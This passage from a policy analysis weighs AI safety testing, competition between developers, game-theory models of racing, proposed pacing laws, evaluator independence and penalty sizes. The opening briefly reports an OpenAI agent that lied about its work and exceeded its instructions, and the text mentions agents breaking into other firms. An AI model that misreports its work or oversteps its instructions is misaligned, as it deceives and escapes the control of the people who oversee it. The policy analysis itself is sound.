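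These decisions are strong evidence that OpenAI's own tests can stop a launch. They are weaker evidence about external review, because the reported concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra came from the company's researchers. The faults were also bad for business, because customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, and another public incident after Hugging Face would have been very expensive. A company has less commercial reason to delay a model that pleases its customers but could help a few of them make a weapon.

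### Is there a trend, and did competition cause it?

OpenAI almost certainly gave testers less time before major launches in 2025 than in 2023. How much less is uncertain, because GPT-4's testing was unusually long and the shortest reported times come from unnamed sources. Since the spring of 2025, the evidence has been mixed. METR had slightly more time with Anthropic's models in September 2026 than with GPT-4.5, Google brought in outsiders before launching Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI delayed or cancelled launches. But developers still gave evaluators early versions of their models, and OpenAI left promised assessments out of its system cards.

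Faster releases help explain why nobody has gone back to six-month tests. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days apart. A six-month test of Mythos 5.1 would have finished long after Mythos 5.2 went on sale. A company could release fewer models and test each for longer, but it would then spend more of the year selling a model older than its rivals'.

Competition probably shortened some tests. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI was hurrying because of it, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, though the date alone doesn't prove a motive. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, as saying that the original framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could have forced Anthropic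 to slow down while its competitors kept building. He does not believe the company made unreasonable judgments as a result.

Automation and smaller updates between models would have shortened testing even without competition, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. Researchers could begin to separate these causes if developers published three dates for every launch: when each outside tester first received the model, when the tester received the final version, and when the model went on sale. Researchers could then check whether the same company gave testers less time when a rival had just launched a model or was about to. Competition would be the likely cause if test periods shrank mainly around rivals' launches, but automation and smaller updates would explain more of the change if test periods shrank just as much at other times.

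## Would a binding rule stop developers from cutting tests?

A law requiring outside tests would stop developers from skipping them only if they stood to lose more by breaking it than they would gain by launching early. A weaker measure might be enough where a faulty model would mostly hurt the company that made it, because that company already has reasons to test and may only need to know that its rivals are testing too. No country has required outside testing of every frontier model for long enough to show whether such a law works, so the evidence comes from game theory, what companies have written about their rivals, and the details of current proposals.

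### Two illustrative games

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a problem from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two rival developers must each choose whether to accept outside review. The table shows one developer's payoffs, using numbers chosen for illustration rather than estimated.

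| Choice | Rival accepts review | Rival skips review |
|---|---|---|
| Accept review | 6 | 3 |
| Skip review, in the prisoner's dilemma | 8 | 4 |
| Skip review, in the assurance game | 5 | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that skips gets 8 instead of 6 if its rival accepts, and 4 instead of 3 if its rival skips. Both developers therefore skip and get 4 each, although they would get 6 each if both accepted. Promising each other to accept doesn't help, because either can gain 2 by breaking the promise if the other keeps it.

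If the expected penalty is above 2, each developer does better by accepting, whatever its rival does. At a penalty of 1.5, a developer that skips alone still gets 6.5, but if both skip, each gets only 2.5, less than the 3 that either could get by accepting while the other skips. The stable result is that one developer skips and the other accepts. A weak law could therefore leave the public with an untested model and put the law-abiding company at a disadvantage.

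The assurance game differs in one number. Accidents now fall mainly on the developer that skipped, through lost customers and lawsuits, so skipping alone pays only 5. Each developer does best by copying the other, which makes both-accept and both-skip stable. If q is the probability that the rival accepts, accepting is better when

6q + 3(1 − q) > 5q + 4(1 − q)

This simplifies to q > 1/2. A developer should accept review if it thinks its rival probably will, and good evidence that the rival is doing so could be enough to persuade it without any penalty. Assurance is harder to get with more rivals. If a developer needed all four of its rivals to accept, and each was independently 80 per cent likely to, the chance of all four accepting would be only 41 per cent, so the developer would skip review.

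Developers are probably in both games, depending on the danger. When a company's agents break into other firms, the company suffers. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. But if a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, most of the victims will have no connection to the developer, and the developer may have gained by skipping the test.

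Liability law can move developers toward the assurance game by making them pay for harm to others. From 9 December 2026, the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Like any liability rule, this works poorly when the damage from a disaster exceeds the company's assets.

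Reputation can also change developers' incentives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the benefit doesn't justify the acceleration, because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate.

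### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

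A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, skill matters more than taking risks.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

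s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If that is more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. With μ and e both set to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. In this version, halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

The race is more dangerous when every team knows every other team's capability. In the same example, the chance of disaster is then 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. More teams generally mean more danger, but extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

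The result about information suggests that external review could encourage racing, because evaluators often publish scores that show rivals how close they are. An evaluator could instead publish which version it tested, for how long and what safety faults it found, while keeping some capability scores private. That would give rivals the assurance they need and less reason to race. However, governments and the public also need to know what models can do, and Armstrong and colleagues caution that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust.

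The model also weakens the case for relying on assurance alone. The teams in it cut safety even though a disaster would leave them with nothing, because a large enough prize outweighs the risk to themselves.

The percentages depend on values of μ and e that nobody can measure, so they aren't forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and no regulator. In it, taking precautions always slows developers down, and no customer prefers a tested product. Real companies sell competing AI systems for years, and some safety work, such as making a system more honest, also makes it easier to sell.

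Later modelling has made the case for regulation more conditional. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers that choose between safe and fast development and copy those that do well. When a developer could win the race soon, those that ignored safety tended to win at society's expense. But developers' interests conflicted with society's only under some combinations of risk and timing, and in long races some rules discouraged risks worth taking. This supports a rule aimed at the most dangerous models more than one that covers all models.

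### Rivals in the companies' own promises

Developers have accounted for competitors' behavior in their safety frameworks. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It reasoned that a rival's dangerous release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

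To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If every developer followed such a clause, none could use it first, but a single careless company could lower the minimum for everyone else.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic no longer promised to do this unilaterally, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer,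 told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The revision also added regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review of them.

Neither text lets a company skip a test because a rival did. Both cover what happens after a test finds a danger. This matters just as much, since a test achieves little if the developer can respond to a bad result by lowering its own standard. The texts also show a gap in California's approach. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for using an exception the developer wrote into it. Only a minimum standard set by law would close this gap.

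### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

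The statement called for the means to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. This fits the assurance game, where developers need a way to check on one another before they can trust an agreement. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company. He argues that governments and companies must lay the groundwork early because they won't be able to coordinate in a hurry.

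Amodei's essay of 30 November goes from tools to duties. It outlines a law with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).
- Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
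- Embedded evaluators would check that companies' safety practices operate as described.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- An agency would stop models that crossed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that the testing and capability rules together nearly amount to a licence to train. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies use for research. He prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, so that officials cannot block a model arbitrarily or in secret.

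Anthropic has already adopted some of this in a weaker form. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work can continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors and competitors. The prisoner's dilemma predicts that a company will ask the law to require a longer wait than it will accept alone.

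The prediction isn't perfect, because Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no law required it. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

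Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait grossly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop altogether. Over six generations of models, a 14-day wait would add at most 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months for the legally required waits Amodei proposes. Whether evaluators would have enough time depends on how much they can finish in each wait, and METR had about 14 days with Anthropic's September models.

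### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture against the November plan. He argued that a big company with a single family of models could most easily bear the plan's fixed costs, and that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

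Parekh notes that the plan is supposed to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. A firm that adapts a small model for its own accounts department should therefore have no obligations under the plan. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them, and they may be right if large customers start demanding the same paperwork from every supplier. Congress could reduce that risk by stating, as the European Commission's guidelines do, that light modifications don't count as new frontier models.

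Sacks's objection to cooperation between rivals is harder to dismiss. In September he accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". An agreement among a few leading firms to slow down could raise prices and keep out competitors, whatever its purpose. A public rule carries less of this risk because the government sets the terms and the companies don't have to negotiate with one another.

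He also objected to an approval process that would replace product liability. The November plan would not do that. In a passage reproduced by Mowshowitz, Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that regulation should add to liability. If Congress kept that principle, an approved company would still have a reason to look for faults the evaluators had missed.

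### Where the plan would and wouldn't reach

The plan's biggest improvement on existing law is its coverage of in-house use. Its duties begin when training or internal use begins, so a company could not avoid them by never releasing the model. Someone would still have to notice when repeated retraining had produced a new model, and evaluators working inside the company are better placed to do that than a regulator who relies on reports.

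A binding rule would make it illegal for the companies it covers to refuse external testing. An agency that can block a training run also has more influence over a company than one that can only fine it afterwards. But developers could still technically comply while giving evaluators an early version or too little access, unless the law specified which version to provide and how much access to give.

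The plan only partly covers open-weight models. An American company near the frontier would have to pass tests before publishing a model. After publication, the waiting period would be much less effective, because any company the law doesn't cover could use the weights for its own research the same day. The plan would not cover models well below the frontier, though users can strip out their safeguards too. Lowering the threshold to include these models would greatly strengthen Sacks's complaint about small firms. According to Willison, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

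Foreign developers are the largest gap in a binding rule. Congress could require a test before a Chinese company sells access to its model in the United States, and could stop American hosting companies from offering untested weights, but it could not stop the Chinese company from training or publishing the model in China. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each 60-to-90-day wait delayed American progress by its full length and Chinese developers never waited, a six-month lead would disappear after two or three generations of models.

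That calculation is too pessimistic, because staff could keep working with older models during each wait, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would be delayed too. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports to China to protect the lead, and he wants safety talks. Still, the longer the waits, the more the plan depends on China accepting something similar.

### Who would test, and who would pay

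If developers choose and pay their evaluators, lenient evaluators will probably win more work, as Bullock expects of Illinois's auditors. Anthropic's June framework would require an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and would use ratings and assignments to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework is much stronger than the company's October draft bill, in which evaluators are self-certified and paid by developers.

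There is good evidence from another industry that it matters who assigns and pays auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

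AI evaluation could work the same way. Developers would pay a levy into a fund, and a public agency would assign licensed evaluators and repeat a sample of their tests. Measuring a model is harder than measuring smoke, so the agency would need its own skilled staff to judge whether a good result came from a safe model or a poor test.

Evaluators can lack independence even when developers don't pay them. Sacks has questioned METR's independence, although METR reviewed Anthropic's models without pay. Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people, and someone evaluating a company may hope to work there. Johnson reports that Anthropic's embedded evaluators also include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a business helping clients adopt Claude, so a strict rule on financial ties would bar it from evaluating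 Anthropic. Requiring evaluators to wait before taking a job with a developer would help, but it would also make recruitment harder.

There aren't enough evaluators yet. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's proposed regime would need, including assessor institutions, "has yet to be built". But the testing would require fairly few people. Suppose ten companies each finish four frontier models a year, and each test takes five people four weeks. That is 4,000 working days, or about 18 full-time staff. Six embedded evaluators at each company would add 60. At $500,000 a person, including overheads, these roughly 80 people would cost about $40 million a year, before computing costs.

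Finding 80 people who can do the work is harder than paying them, since AI developers want to hire the same people and can offer them shares. A sensible law would phase in its duties, starting with the most capable models. It should also state what happens when no evaluator is available. If a launch can go ahead without an evaluation, developers gain from a shortage of evaluators. If the launch must wait, a rival's model may go on sale first only because its developer booked an evaluator earlier.

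### How large a penalty

A penalty deters only in proportion to the chance of being caught. To make skipping unprofitable,

chance of detection × penalty > gain from skipping

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer gains 2 by cutting tests. To deter this, the penalty must exceed 4 if the regulator catches half of offenders, and 20 if it catches one in ten. For a developer that saves $200 million by skipping a month of testing, the penalty must exceed $400 million in the first case and $2 billion in the second.

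California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too small to deter such a developer, even if the state always caught it. A European fine of $600 million would deter it only if the chance of detection were above one in three. Courts may hesitate to impose very large fines, and a company may be unable to pay them.

A suspension can work better, since it takes away the market time the developer was trying to gain. If skipping tests saves 30 days and the regulator catches one offender in four, a suspension of more than 120 days removes the expected advantage. Suspending an open-weight model has little effect once people have copies.

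Raising the chance of detection is often cheaper than raising the fine. If one inspection has a 20 per cent chance of catching a continuing violation, four independent quarterly inspections would have about a 59 per cent chance. The fine needed to offset a $200 million gain would then fall from $1 billion to about $340 million. Permanent evaluators and protected whistleblowers could raise the chance of detection further.

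If the law requires a certificate before a public launch, anyone can see without an inspection that a company has launched without one. Heavy penalties and resident evaluators matter more for violations that outsiders can't see, such as using an untested model internally or withholding a bad result.
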